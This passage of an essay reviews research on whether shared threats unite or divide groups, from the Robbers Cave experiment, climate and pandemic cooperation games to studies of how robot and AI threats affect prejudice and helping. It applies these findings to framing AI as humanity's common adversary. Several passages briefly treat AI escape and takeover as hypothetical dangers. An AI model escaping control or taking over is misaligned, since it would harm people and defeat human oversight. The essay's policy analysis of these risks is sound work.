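During the tournament at Robbers Cave, Mason, the Eagles' best athlete, replaced their first leader, Craig. Mason was intent on winning and led the attempt to avenge the Rattlers' last raid. He later got on well with individual Rattlers but kept saying that the Eagles should do things by themselves. As the groups mixed, the other Eagles followed him less and less, and by the end he was no longer their leader. Sherif and colleagues suggest that his part in the conflict may partly explain why he resisted making peace.

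In *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (2013), Pat Barclay and Stephen Benard tested whether people exaggerate outside threats to their group. In three studies, people played a cooperative game in which their group faced such a threat and some players held privileged positions that earned them more money. Players could pay to make the threat look worse to the others than it was. Many did, and those in privileged positions paid more. The exaggeration was worth the money because frightened players contributed more to the group and privileged players kept their positions.

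Competing for the top position encouraged players to exaggerate the threat, beyond the effect of holding that position. The players who cooperated least also tended to exaggerate most.

This gives some support to O'Sullivan's suspicion that warnings about superintelligence serve the companies that issue them. But it cannot show that any particular warning is false, since someone at the top of a company may also be the first to see a real danger. Barclay and Benard's players knew how large the threat was and lied about it for profit, whereas AI executives disagree among themselves about the threat. A researcher who resigns to warn the public also gives up a privileged position. The experiment is some reason to listen more carefully to warnings from people who lose something by giving them.

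### When a threat unites a group and when it splits it

The German sociologist Georg Simmel wrote in 1908 that conflict with outsiders forces a group to settle its internal quarrels or fall apart over them. War might be a deeply divided state's last chance to overcome its divisions, or might break it up for good. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser argued that a group unites only if its members already think it worth preserving and see the danger as a threat to all of them. If some members think the danger concerns only "them" and not "us", the group will probably divide.

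Twenty years later, the political scientist Arthur Stein reviewed research from several disciplines in *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) and reached a similar view with more conditions. Outside conflict tends to unite a group if it threatens all the members equally and if acting together might help. The group must already exist and have some agreement among its members. It must also be able to support them emotionally, and it needs leaders who can enforce unity, especially on those who do not feel threatened.

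The Robbers Cave experiment was designed to meet most of these conditions. The water shortage affected everyone, the tank could be repaired, and an adult finished the repair when the boys lost interest. The two groups began with no common identity. This suggests either that Stein's requirement of earlier agreement is not absolute, or that boys who shared a language, a city, a religion and a way of life already had enough in common.

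Simmel also thought that complete victory could harm a group by removing the pressure that held it together, so some groups would be wise to make sure they always had enemies. The 1949 softball game fits this view, as does the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which broke down soon after Germany's defeat. Barclay and Benard's results add the concern that a leader whose authority depends on a threat has a motive to prolong it or find another.

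A shared task can also have little lasting effect. The boys who had rejoiced together at the water tank were enemies again by supper. After several tasks, though, they had formed habits that did not depend on an emergency, such as taking turns to enter the dining hall first. Sherif thought the effect of shared tasks accumulated and doubted that one meeting or success would be enough.

### When the group is everyone

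Common enemies are usually people, like the softball team and the rival groups in the games. If humanity unites against AI, no humans need be left out, so Sherif's main objection is much weaker. The objection applies again if people start treating engineers, companies or members of a social movement as AI's allies, as some did in the dispute over "handoverism".

Humanity so far has no outside group to define itself against, as football fans do. Gaertner and Dovidio's results suggest that such a contrast is not essential, because their participants formed a wider group without an opponent. But that group was six people around a table who could all see one another, so the finding may not extend to humanity as a whole. More recent experiments on people's reactions to robots and AI address whether AI can provide the missing contrast.

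Coser's and Stein's conditions are harder to meet for humanity as a whole. Humanity has no leader who can enforce unity on those who feel safe. AI also doesn't threaten everyone equally, at least in the near future, since some states and companies expect to gain wealth and power from it while others fear for their jobs or power grids. The water shortage at Robbers Cave might have united the boys less if one group, the Rattlers, had owned the tank. Only a takeover or extinction would threaten everyone equally, and people disagree most about those dangers. Climate change and the pandemic raised the same difficulty because they endangered all countries, but not to the same degree.

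Superordinate goals apply to humanity as a whole more easily than common enemies do, because they don't require an outsider. For instance, the United States and China might both want early warning of an escaped AI system, but neither could get worldwide coverage alone. By Sherif's reasoning, a series of such tasks would work better than one large agreement, and each task would have to matter to both countries. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because nobody will ensure that the tasks are solvable or stop one side from deciding it can manage alone. Sherif seems to have understood that countries, unlike his campers, had no one overseeing them. In notes from 1966, which Bazar reproduces, he called for a world organisation that could apply sanctions "even to the mightiest & wealthiest nations".

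## What climate change and the pandemic show about shared threats

On 26 March 2020 the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, promised "a united front against this common threat", meaning COVID-19. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories restricting exports of masks, medicines or other goods because of the pandemic. The response to climate change has been similar. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, but the world emits more carbon dioxide now than it did then.

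Climate change and the pandemic are the two best-studied dangers common to all countries. Neither has intentions, so the evidence applies more to the hazard frame than to the common adversary frame. Psychologists have measured how people feel about foreigners after thinking about a shared danger. Evidence about what governments do is separate, because a government may act quite differently from how its citizens feel.

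### Reminders of a warming planet

Some psychologists think that reminders of their own death make people cling to their own culture and become more hostile to outsiders. *Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War* (Pyszczynski, Motyl and colleagues, 2012) tested whether thinking about climate change could counteract this. Pacific Standard's *Accepting a Warming Planet Could Cool Urge To Go To War* describes one experiment, in which 56 American students gave their views on a possible war with Iran. Those who had thought about their own death supported war more, unless they had also imagined the effects of climate change on the whole world.

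Another of the experiments took place in January 2009, during Israel's invasion of Gaza, with 100 students who were Palestinian citizens of Israel. Thoughts of death and climate change made those who already felt a strong bond with all people more willing to live in peace with Israeli Jews. Among the others, support for peace fell slightly. The shared threat seemed to help only where a sense of common humanity already existed, which weakens the hope that such a threat will create one.

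These experiments were small and build on an effect that other researchers have struggled to reproduce. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories had repeated a classic study of death reminders and found no effect. In *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, a conference poster about 273 students, King and Williamson (2024) even found that reminders of death and of climate change both made people think worse of outsiders.

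In 2012, Immo Fritsche and colleagues also found a hostile reaction among German and British participants, who became more authoritarian and thought worse of groups such as drug dealers and violent offenders after reading alarming facts about climate change. Fritsche argues that people feel helpless because nobody can stop climate change alone, and that they regain a sense of control by acting as members of a group, for example by punishing people who seem to weaken it. Later experiments found that climate threats increased ethnocentrism in Austria and conformity in Germany.

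Fritsche then helped to run a much larger test, which mostly failed to confirm the earlier result. *The Effect of Climate Change Threat on Public Attitudes* (Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen, 2024) reports three experiments, with 616, 587 and 535 white British participants. Half read 18 facts about how climate change would affect Britain, such as the increase in heatwave deaths. The others read 18 facts about things like rivers and birds. After a delay, everyone rated various groups from 1 to 10.

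The facts about climate change clearly upset people, but on average they did not change how people rated any minority. In the first experiment, Muslims and Pakistanis scored 6.03 after the alarming facts and 5.96 after the neutral ones. The researchers also could not reproduce the 2012 finding about drug dealers and other "dangerous" groups, a large effect found in only 55 people. However, the new participants rated these groups so low to begin with that their scores could hardly fall.

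The exception was people who doubted that Britain could do much about climate change, who rated Muslims and Pakistanis lower after reading the alarming facts. In the first experiment, the estimated change in rating was a drop of about one point for someone who scored Britain's ability at 2 out of 7, and a rise of about 0.6 points for someone who scored it at 7. This pattern appeared in all three experiments, but it was weak, and Shanaah and colleagues chose to focus on these two minorities after registering a different plan. If the pattern is real, frightening people about AI while implying that their own country can do nothing could worsen their attitudes toward minorities.

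All these experiments used reminders of the threat, and actual climate damage may have stronger effects. *Why the impacts of climate change may make us less likely to reduce emissions* argues that warming will widen inequality, increase migration and raise the risk of conflict, all of which have helped authoritarian populists. According to the paper, this outcome is at least as likely as the hopeful one, in which worsening weather persuades voters to support ambitious climate policies.

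### A war or a race

Calling a shared danger an enemy seems to make it more alarming, at least sometimes. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau had people read a short article that described American efforts to cut carbon emissions as a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply an issue. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race.

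But both metaphors in this experiment made climate change the opponent, whereas politicians who talk about the AI race usually mean a race against China. The result is also about how dangerous climate change seemed to readers, and gives no sign that they became friendlier to foreigners.

The pandemic offers less support for war metaphors. In the COVID-19 experiment mentioned earlier, military language did not directly affect whether people accepted warlike claims. It also did not unite the leaders who used it. In early 2020 Xi Jinping declared a "people's war" on the virus and Donald Trump called himself a wartime president. By March, Trump was talking about the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan.

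Alarm may also be better at spreading a message than at getting people to act on it. *Addressing Climate Change With Behavioral Science* tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions did the most to make people willing to share information about climate change. But none of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

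### How people treated foreigners during the pandemic

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Covid-19 Crisis and Hostility against Foreigners*, measured hostility by letting people destroy part of another person's real-money payment, which economists call a money-burning task. They ran the experiment during the first wave of the pandemic with 2,186 people, a representative sample of the Czech population. The researchers first drew some participants' attention to the COVID-19 crisis, and these participants became more hostile to foreigners.

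The foreigners came from the European Union, the United States and Asia. If participants had only blamed the country where the outbreak began, they would probably have punished only the Asians. The evidence is stronger than that from most of the climate studies, because the sample was large and representative and the choices affected someone's income. Still, it comes from one country under lockdown, and the hostility may have faded later. An earlier version of the paper, *COVID-19 Crisis Fuels Hostility against Foreigners* (2020), concluded that governments trying to restore trade and cooperation would have to repair social as well as economic damage.

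In an online survey in 2020, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and colleagues found that people who identify with all humanity were more likely to follow health advice and more willing to help strangers. But Jay Van Bavel and colleagues surveyed almost 50,000 people in 67 countries and found that those who identified more with their nation also reported more distancing and hygiene and more support for public health policies.

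Both surveys are correlational, so they do not show that the pandemic made anyone feel closer to humanity. They also mostly concern what people do for others nearby. Someone can wear a mask out of patriotism and still want the government to keep every vaccine for its own country.

### The threshold game

States negotiate over climate change with their own interests in mind, and economists have designed games to imitate this. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) investigated why countries agree on a goal that would reduce the risk of catastrophe and then act as if there were no risk. They recruited 400 students in Germany to play in groups of ten, without telling them the game was about the climate.

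Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, a catastrophe occurred and every player lost €15.

Without the threshold, no player would have a selfish reason to buy chips, because even a cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and pays back only 5. With the threshold, each player has a selfish reason to buy if the others do. If everyone buys 15 chips, each player spends €6, receives €7.50 and ends up with €32.50. A player who buys none while the others buy 15 each would cause the catastrophe and end up with €22.75. But if nobody else buys any, buying alone is pointless, and everyone ends up with €16. This is an assurance game, like the AI race between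 two states that both fear losing control.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. The group can be certain of safety only if everyone buys the maximum of 20 chips, which would leave each player with €30. But above 100, each chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. The buyer of an expensive chip therefore pays €1 and gets back 20 cents, including the usual 5, while the group gets €2. If everyone else buys 20 chips, a player who buys only the ten cheap ones would end up with an average of €38 instead of €30.

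Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested what happened when players did not know how large the loss would be.

| Threshold | Loss to each player | Average target proposed | Chips pledged per group | Chips bought per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
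| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players coped well when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but not when they didn't know the threshold that would trigger it. Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed and pledged more than the other groups, but bought only about half as many chips as those groups did. About four in five of their players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent when the threshold was known. Two groups failed despite knowing the threshold, and in each of them a single player had broken a pledge.

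Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty a group could tolerate. An expensive chip is worth €15 divided by the width of the uncertain range, plus 5 cents, so it pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. The results fit this threshold closely. No group avoided catastrophe when the range was 20, 30 or 100 chips wide, but 40 percent did when it was 10 chips wide.

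The finding that groups cooperate less when a threshold is uncertain has held up better than the studies of attitudes. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a game in which six players with $40 each had ten rounds to contribute enough money to reach a threshold. If the group fell short, players lost 90 percent of whatever they had left. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90 percent of groups reached it. When it could be anything up to $240, only 30 percent of groups contributed $120.

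Ten groups learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132. This seemed to help, since seven of them reached $120, but with so few groups the improvement could have been due to chance. Only two of the ten paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so warning of a catastrophe may still be better than describing gradual harm.

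Real climate negotiations look rather like the games with an uncertain threshold. Governments adopted a limit of 2°C at Copenhagen in 2009 and attributed it to science, although scientists had not identified a threshold at that temperature. The Paris Agreement added the aspiration of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and countries again pledged less than they needed to meet their goals. However, the resemblance does not prove that uncertainty caused the shortfall. Governments also have to deal with elections and oil companies, and the United States has twice announced, after a change of president, that it would leave the Paris Agreement.

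### What governments did about COVID-19

Governments had less excuse for uncertainty about the pandemic, because by March 2020 they could see people dying in Italian hospitals. Early that month, Germany banned most exports of protective equipment, including to Italy. A year later, India stopped most vaccine exports when its own infections rose sharply. This badly disrupted COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing programme that depended on doses made in India. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022.

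Delivering a billion vaccine doses still took a lot of cooperation, and scientists cooperated better than governments in some ways. Researchers in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, which allowed companies elsewhere to start designing vaccines almost at once. Governments had a selfish reason to vaccinate the whole world, since new variants could emerge anywhere, but they had a stronger reason to vaccinate their own voters first.

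On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement to try to improve the response to the next pandemic. The agreement will be legally binding, and the World Health Organization (WHO) calls it the first of its kind. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that countries could agree only by postponing the most contentious details, which concern how quickly countries must share data about new pathogens and who then gets the vaccines, drugs and tests. These details are to go in an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without it.

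Poorer countries fear that they will hand over dangerous pathogens and then have to wait for the vaccines. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the African countries, called access to pathogens and a share of the benefits inseparable. The African countries want countries or regions to hold the pathogen samples and data, and manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. Some negotiators objected that companies could obtain genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." This is much like the assurance game, since each side wants the exchange but doubts that the other will keep to it.

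NPR reported little progress in the September 2026 talks, while Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that positions were converging in a mostly calm atmosphere. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it comes into force, which will probably be at least eight years after the pandemic began.

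### Four conditions for cooperation

Countries cooperate more easily if they know where the danger begins. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, players did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor how likely it was to be at any given point. AI resembles that case more than climate change does, because there is no agreed measure of how capable a system can become before people lose control of it. Governments could still agree on a limit, but each would be tempted to argue that the real danger lay slightly beyond it.

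Cooperation is also easier when everyone has about as much to lose. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three of the six players give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing and so ended up richer. Once players could choose for themselves, the rich still gave much less. Groups were far more likely to avoid catastrophe if players could make pledges, because the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. The United States and China have most of the advanced AI and expect most of the gains, so other countries may want them to accept limits first.

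The cost of acting affects cooperation even when nobody doubts the danger. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested 750 people in groups of five. When groups had to give up half their money to reach a known threshold, all of them did. When they had to give up three-quarters, only 64 percent did, and only 28 percent did if the threshold was uncertain.

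A treaty can change what a country gains or loses by cooperating. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this made joining worthwhile for each country as long as enough others joined, and they expect such methods to work better than fear alone. A state that hopes to gain military and economic power from AI could lose a great deal by holding back. A treaty might offset some of this loss by denying outsiders chips or customers, but that would be hard to do to the United States or China.

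Cooperation suffers when countries can blame each other. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. The following month China imposed tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley. China said Australia was selling the barley too cheaply, but many Australians saw the tariffs as punishment. A government that expects to be blamed has a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak that other countries need to hear about quickly. Blame is likely to be a bigger problem with AI, because an escaped model has a known developer and home country, and that country's government may have encouraged the company to build it.

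## Experiments on how AI as a threat changes people's behaviour

Psychologists can't directly test Ronald Reagan's suggestion that an alien threat would unite humanity. However, they have reminded people of robots, sometimes as colleagues and sometimes as a danger, and then measured how those people felt about others. Participants became slightly less prejudiced against other groups in one set of studies, and slightly less willing to help in another. Further experiments measured how people treat AI itself, which matters if AI systems respond to the way people behave towards them.

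### Robots as a contrast with humans

*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested two opposing predictions in six studies with more than 3,000 participants. The first is that robots could make the differences between people look small. Christians and Muslims disagree about religion, for example, but both are made of flesh and blood, unlike robots. Noticing this might increase panhumanism, the feeling of being close to all humans regardless of race, religion or country. The second prediction is that robots will take jobs and human groups will fight over those that remain.

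In the first study, 181 people recruited online rated how anxious various groups made them. Those who were more anxious about robots tended to be less prejudiced against immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation, but the correlations were weak (between −0.16 and −0.25). For part of the analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer, to allow for people who give everything high scores. This can produce a negative correlation by itself, because someone who rates robots above their own average has to rate something else below it.

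The second study was an experiment with 323 people. Some read an article called "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking more and more human jobs. The others read "Robots: Just a Fad?", which described rising automation as largely a myth. Out of four outgroups, readers of the first article rejected an average of 0.38 as neighbours, compared with 0.59 for readers of the second. Readers of the first article were also less anxious about outgroups. These effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22), so a random reader of the first article would be less prejudiced than a random reader of the second about 56 times out of 100. There was no neutral article, so the first may have reduced prejudice or the second may have increased it.

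In the third study, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of the same four outgroups as their child's spouse, their manager, their doctor in a risky operation, a politician or a military commander. Some of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and they rated the human groups almost 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who did not rate the robot. This result is statistically strong but has a simple alternative explanation. People who also rate a robot may put it near the bottom of the scale and move all the human groups up, without thinking any better of immigrants.

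In the fourth study, 729 people each played the treasurer of a future community and divided an imaginary $3,000 in bonuses among its workers, whose photographs they saw one at a time. An equal split would have given each worker $100. When all the workers were human, Black workers got $4.67 less than white workers on average. When some were robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between white and Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but chance could easily explain that change.

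The last two studies tested whether panhumanism was the reason. In the fifth, 583 people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time when they had felt very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted twelve groups, including Muslims, Hispanics and right-wing extremists, into their own box or a separate one. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in their own box than the others did, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. But writing about robots did not make people less prejudiced overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the unusual sorting task distracted them, or that the result was a fluke.

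The sixth study, with 607 people, did find less prejudice. Participants read that robots might soon be marrying people, taking their jobs and running for office. They then chose from pictures of two circles, representing themselves and humanity, that overlapped to different degrees. They chose more overlap than a control group did and rated outgroups about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect was similar for white, Black and Hispanic Americans. However, the researchers also asked them in the text to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to revealing the hoped-for result.

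Across all six studies, Jackson and colleagues estimate an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26). This partly supports Reagan's intuition, but it doesn't support the idea that people need an enemy, because the robots in the treasurer game were colleagues who lived beside humans with roughly equal status, and the third study didn't mention any danger either. If these results hold, noticing that robots are not human may be enough to produce the effect.

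### Anxiety about humanity's future

*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports eight studies and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Two of the studies used surveys of more than 50,000 Europeans. In the 2017 survey, people who worried more about robots tended to live in countries where fewer people gave to charity, volunteered or helped strangers. This is weak evidence, because it compares one person's worries with a whole country's generosity. The 2012 survey allowed a better comparison because it could compare people in the same country. Each extra point of worry about robots went with about 0.08 points less support for humanitarian aid, with both measured on four-point scales.

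The other studies recruited people through Credamo, a Chinese survey platform, or at a university. An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (2024), describes them in detail. In one experiment, 270 people watched a video of robots that either walked, opened doors and talked to people, or failed at almost everything. Those who saw the capable robots agreed slightly less with statements such as "I want to help others" (an average of 5.20 out of 7, compared with 5.44). But videos of clumsy robots can be funny, and amusement may make people more generous. When the researchers accounted for how much people enjoyed the video, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

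In another experiment, 270 people wrote at least 100 words about how robots might threaten them or how robots might help. Those who wrote about threats then said they would be less likely to do favours, such as giving a stranger directions when running late. The researchers repeated the writing task with 161 university students, then asked them to write a letter of encouragement to poor children in remote areas. The students who had written about threats wrote letters about 40 percent shorter. This is the only one of the eight studies in which the researchers observed people actually doing something for others. However, the comparison group had written about helpful robots, which may have made them think about being helpful.

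Xu and colleagues think the cause is collective anxiety, which is worry about the future of a whole group, in this case humanity. People who felt more threatened by robots had less confidence in humanity's survival, and people with less confidence were less willing to help. But a gloomy person might both fear for humanity and have little energy for other people, so temperament could explain the link between low confidence and unwillingness to help. If Xu and colleagues are right, the common adversary frame could make people less willing to help, because those who warn of an enemy of all humanity want their audience to fear for humanity's future.

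The results are also statistically fragile. In four of the five experiments, the p-value for the main difference was between 0.02 and 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 2 to 5 percent of the time. Real effects usually produce a wider spread of p-values, including some much smaller ones, so this cluster is a reason for caution. The same caution applies to the newspaper experiment by Jackson and colleagues, where the two significant results had p-values of 0.044 and 0.048.

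### Similar articles with opposite effects

In their fifth study, Xu and colleagues adapted the two newspaper articles Jackson and colleagues had used. Participants read one of the articles, then named someone from a group they belonged to or from one they did not, and answered questions about how important it was to help that person.

| | Jackson and colleagues, second study | Xu and colleagues, fifth study |
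|---|---|---|
| **Alarming article** | "Robots: Here to Stay?" | "Robots: Replacing Human Labor?" |
| **Reassuring article** | "Robots: Just a Fad?" | "Robots: Just a Passing Fad?" |
| **Neutral article** | None | None |
| **Participants** | 323, through Amazon Mechanical Turk | 400, through Credamo |
| **Outcome** | Prejudice against four outgroups | Willingness to help one named person |
| **After the alarming article** | Slightly less prejudice | Less willingness to help an outsider (3.76 out of 7, against 4.26), no change towards an insider |

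Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies made robots noticeable without making them threatening. That is true of the treasurer game, but "Robots: Here to Stay?" was about robots taking people's jobs. The Chinese article did go further, describing robots as a real threat to humans.

The difference in what the studies measured may matter more, because someone can become happier to live next door to a Muslim family and less inclined to do favours for anyone. The outsider in the Chinese study was also a single person chosen by the participant, who might have been a foreigner or just an unpopular colleague. The studies also took place in different countries and at different times. Jackson and colleagues finished their paper in 2019, while Xu and colleagues submitted theirs in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT had made AI a much more familiar worry.

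Thinking about robots might therefore affect people in three ways. Noticing a non-human group might make other humans seem more alike (panhumanism), fear for one's job might make them seem like competitors, and anxiety about humanity might make helping them seem pointless. Xu and colleagues measured all three in the experiment with essays about threats. Panhumanism did not explain why people became less helpful. Job insecurity seemed to explain part of the change when the researchers analysed it alone, but not when they also included anxiety about humanity.

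In a better test, different people would read about the same robots described as colleagues, as rivals for jobs or as attackers, and another group would read about something unrelated. The test would measure both prejudice and helping, in both America and China. Neither team did this, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the American studies since, though public interest in AI has grown greatly.

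Xu and colleagues also suggest that a threat from robots might fail to unite people because people do not think of robots as having full minds. In their account, this makes a robot an unsatisfying opponent, so people who feel threatened look for human scapegoats instead. If so, AI with aims of its own might be better at drawing hostility away from foreigners. The robots in these experiments took jobs or blurred the line between humans and machines, but none deliberately worked against people, so the experiments did not test this possibility.

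Making AI seem more like a person could have the opposite effect of what Jackson and colleagues hope for. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five experiments on whether machines that seem to have feelings lead people to treat other humans worse. In the first, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour, then judged plans to treat employees less well, such as replacing their hot meals with meal-replacement shakes. The worry is that people who think a robot can enjoy dancing may start to see humans as more like machines. In a related experiment in the *Methodological Details Appendix*, people gave less to charity after encountering AI that looked more human. Robots may bring people together only while they remain obviously different from humans.

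### Automation and attitudes to foreigners

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging than the American experiments. Jackson and colleagues also collected data from 37 countries and found that open prejudice against outgroups increased more in the countries that automated fastest over 42 years, partly because of rising unemployment. Countries differ in many other ways, so the data cannot show that automation caused these increases, but there is no sign in them that it brought people together.

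Other researchers have found similar patterns among individuals. Marija Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reported in 2020 that people who were more concerned about automation had more negative attitudes towards immigrants. Xu and colleagues also cite the political scientist Nicole Wu, whose papers include "Restrict foreigners, not robots". She found that the threat of automation made people want to restrict immigration and foreign goods.

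Robots can also harm relations between coworkers. A 2023 paper by Kai Chi Yam and colleagues linked exposure to robots at work with job insecurity, burnout and rudeness to colleagues. Joshua Jackson and Kurt Gray co-wrote both this paper and the earlier, hopeful one about prejudice with Noah Castelo. The two findings are compatible, because a worker may feel more connected to humanity after reading about robots and still be rude to a colleague when one of them is about to lose their job.

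Jackson and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the conflict between their experiments and the national data. People may see a humanoid robot in a factory as a member of another group, but a self-checkout machine as merely an economic change, with nobody to contrast with humans. They may also not know that a machine took their job, and so blame immigrants or foreign competitors. Supporters of the common adversary frame could try to address both problems by telling people what is causing the harm and giving it a recognisable face. But most AI is software without a face, and people who learn that AI took their jobs may still blame the company that installed it or the country that built it.

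People who feel threatened may also want stronger leaders. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity* reports research in which the threat from robots made people feel less in control, which increased their preference for social hierarchy. The researchers think a clear order of rank makes the world feel predictable again. Immo Fritsche explains authoritarian reactions to climate change in a similar way, though a larger study mostly failed to confirm those reactions.

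### Exploiting cooperative machines

Some experiments measure how people treat AI rather than how AI changes the way they treat each other. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues published nine experiments in which people played economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with either another person or an AI. The players expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, contrary to the usual theory that people mistrust algorithms. But when they expected their partner to cooperate, they were more likely to take advantage of an AI than of a person by not cooperating in return.

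Players can behave this way without being hostile to AI. They may reason that a computer program does not need the money and will not mind losing. But an AI with its own goals would lose out whatever the players' reasons. The argument for making peace with AI through trade assumes that people will keep their side of a bargain, and these experiments suggest that some would not unless a court enforced it.

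The tendency to exploit artificial partners more than human ones is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus and colleagues compared players in the United States and Japan. The American players again showed this tendency, but the Japanese players treated both kinds of partner much alike. Guilt seems to explain part of the difference, since the Japanese players felt worse about exploiting a machine than the Americans did. Two countries are too few to show which features of a culture matter, but the result shows that people's treatment of machines depends on more than the game's incentives.

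The effect of labelling a player as AI also depends on the rules of the game. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes games in which some people had a teammate labelled as AI and others had only human teammates. Players saw how the group behaved as a whole, but not what each member did. Both sets of players found their teammates about equally fair and trustworthy, and their cooperation depended on the group's behaviour, not on the label. Those with an AI teammate felt slightly less pressure to do what the others expected, and thought of it more as a tool than as a teammate. People may be more inclined to exploit a machine when they can single it out.

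Agreeing on something trivial can affect how people treat an agent as much as whether it is human or AI. *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* describes an experiment in which people made a judgement about dots and then divided resources with another agent. They gave more to agents that had made the same judgement. The researchers had expected stronger discrimination against AI, but people favoured agreeing agents over disagreeing ones about equally whether the agents were AI or human. This casts doubt on the hope that humans will naturally unite against AI. If people treat an AI better for agreeing about dots, they may also side with one that shares their politics.

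*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, notes that people may see a cooperative machine as less entitled to fair treatment in return than a cooperative person. It cites a 2025 study by Kinga Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced this bias. It also cites evidence that artificial agents placed in human groups can make members favour their own side less and treat outsiders more kindly. An AI might therefore improve relations between human groups by joining those groups, which is almost the reverse of uniting people against it.

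### What people expect from AI

What people are told about an AI can change how they experience it. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to an AI mental health companion. Beforehand, they told some people that it cared about them, some that it wanted to manipulate them, and the rest that it had no motives. These descriptions had nothing to do with how the AI worked, but people who expected a caring AI found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

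The warning convinced fewer people than the praise did. Of the people told that the AI was caring, 88 percent came to see it that way, but only 44 percent of those told that it was manipulative believed this afterwards. Most of the others evidently trusted their own experience of a friendly chatbot more than the warning. Calling AI an enemy may likewise fail to persuade people who use it every day to write letters and plan holidays.

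With the more advanced of the study's two chatbots, conversations also became more positive over time when people expected care and more negative when they expected manipulation. A language model tends to respond in the tone of the person talking to it, so suspicion can bring out replies that seem to confirm it. This small self-fulfilling prophecy affected only the tone of the conversation and did not make the chatbot dangerous. Whether a model can acquire lasting hostility from what people write about AI depends instead on how developers train it.

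*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) separates the idea that an AI governs itself from the idea that it has feelings, which stories about AI often combine. Describing an AI as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening, while describing it as sentient did more to make people think it deserved moral consideration. The common adversary frame relies on autonomy. A writer who gives an AI villain fear or anger to make it more vivid might unintentionally make readers sympathise with it.

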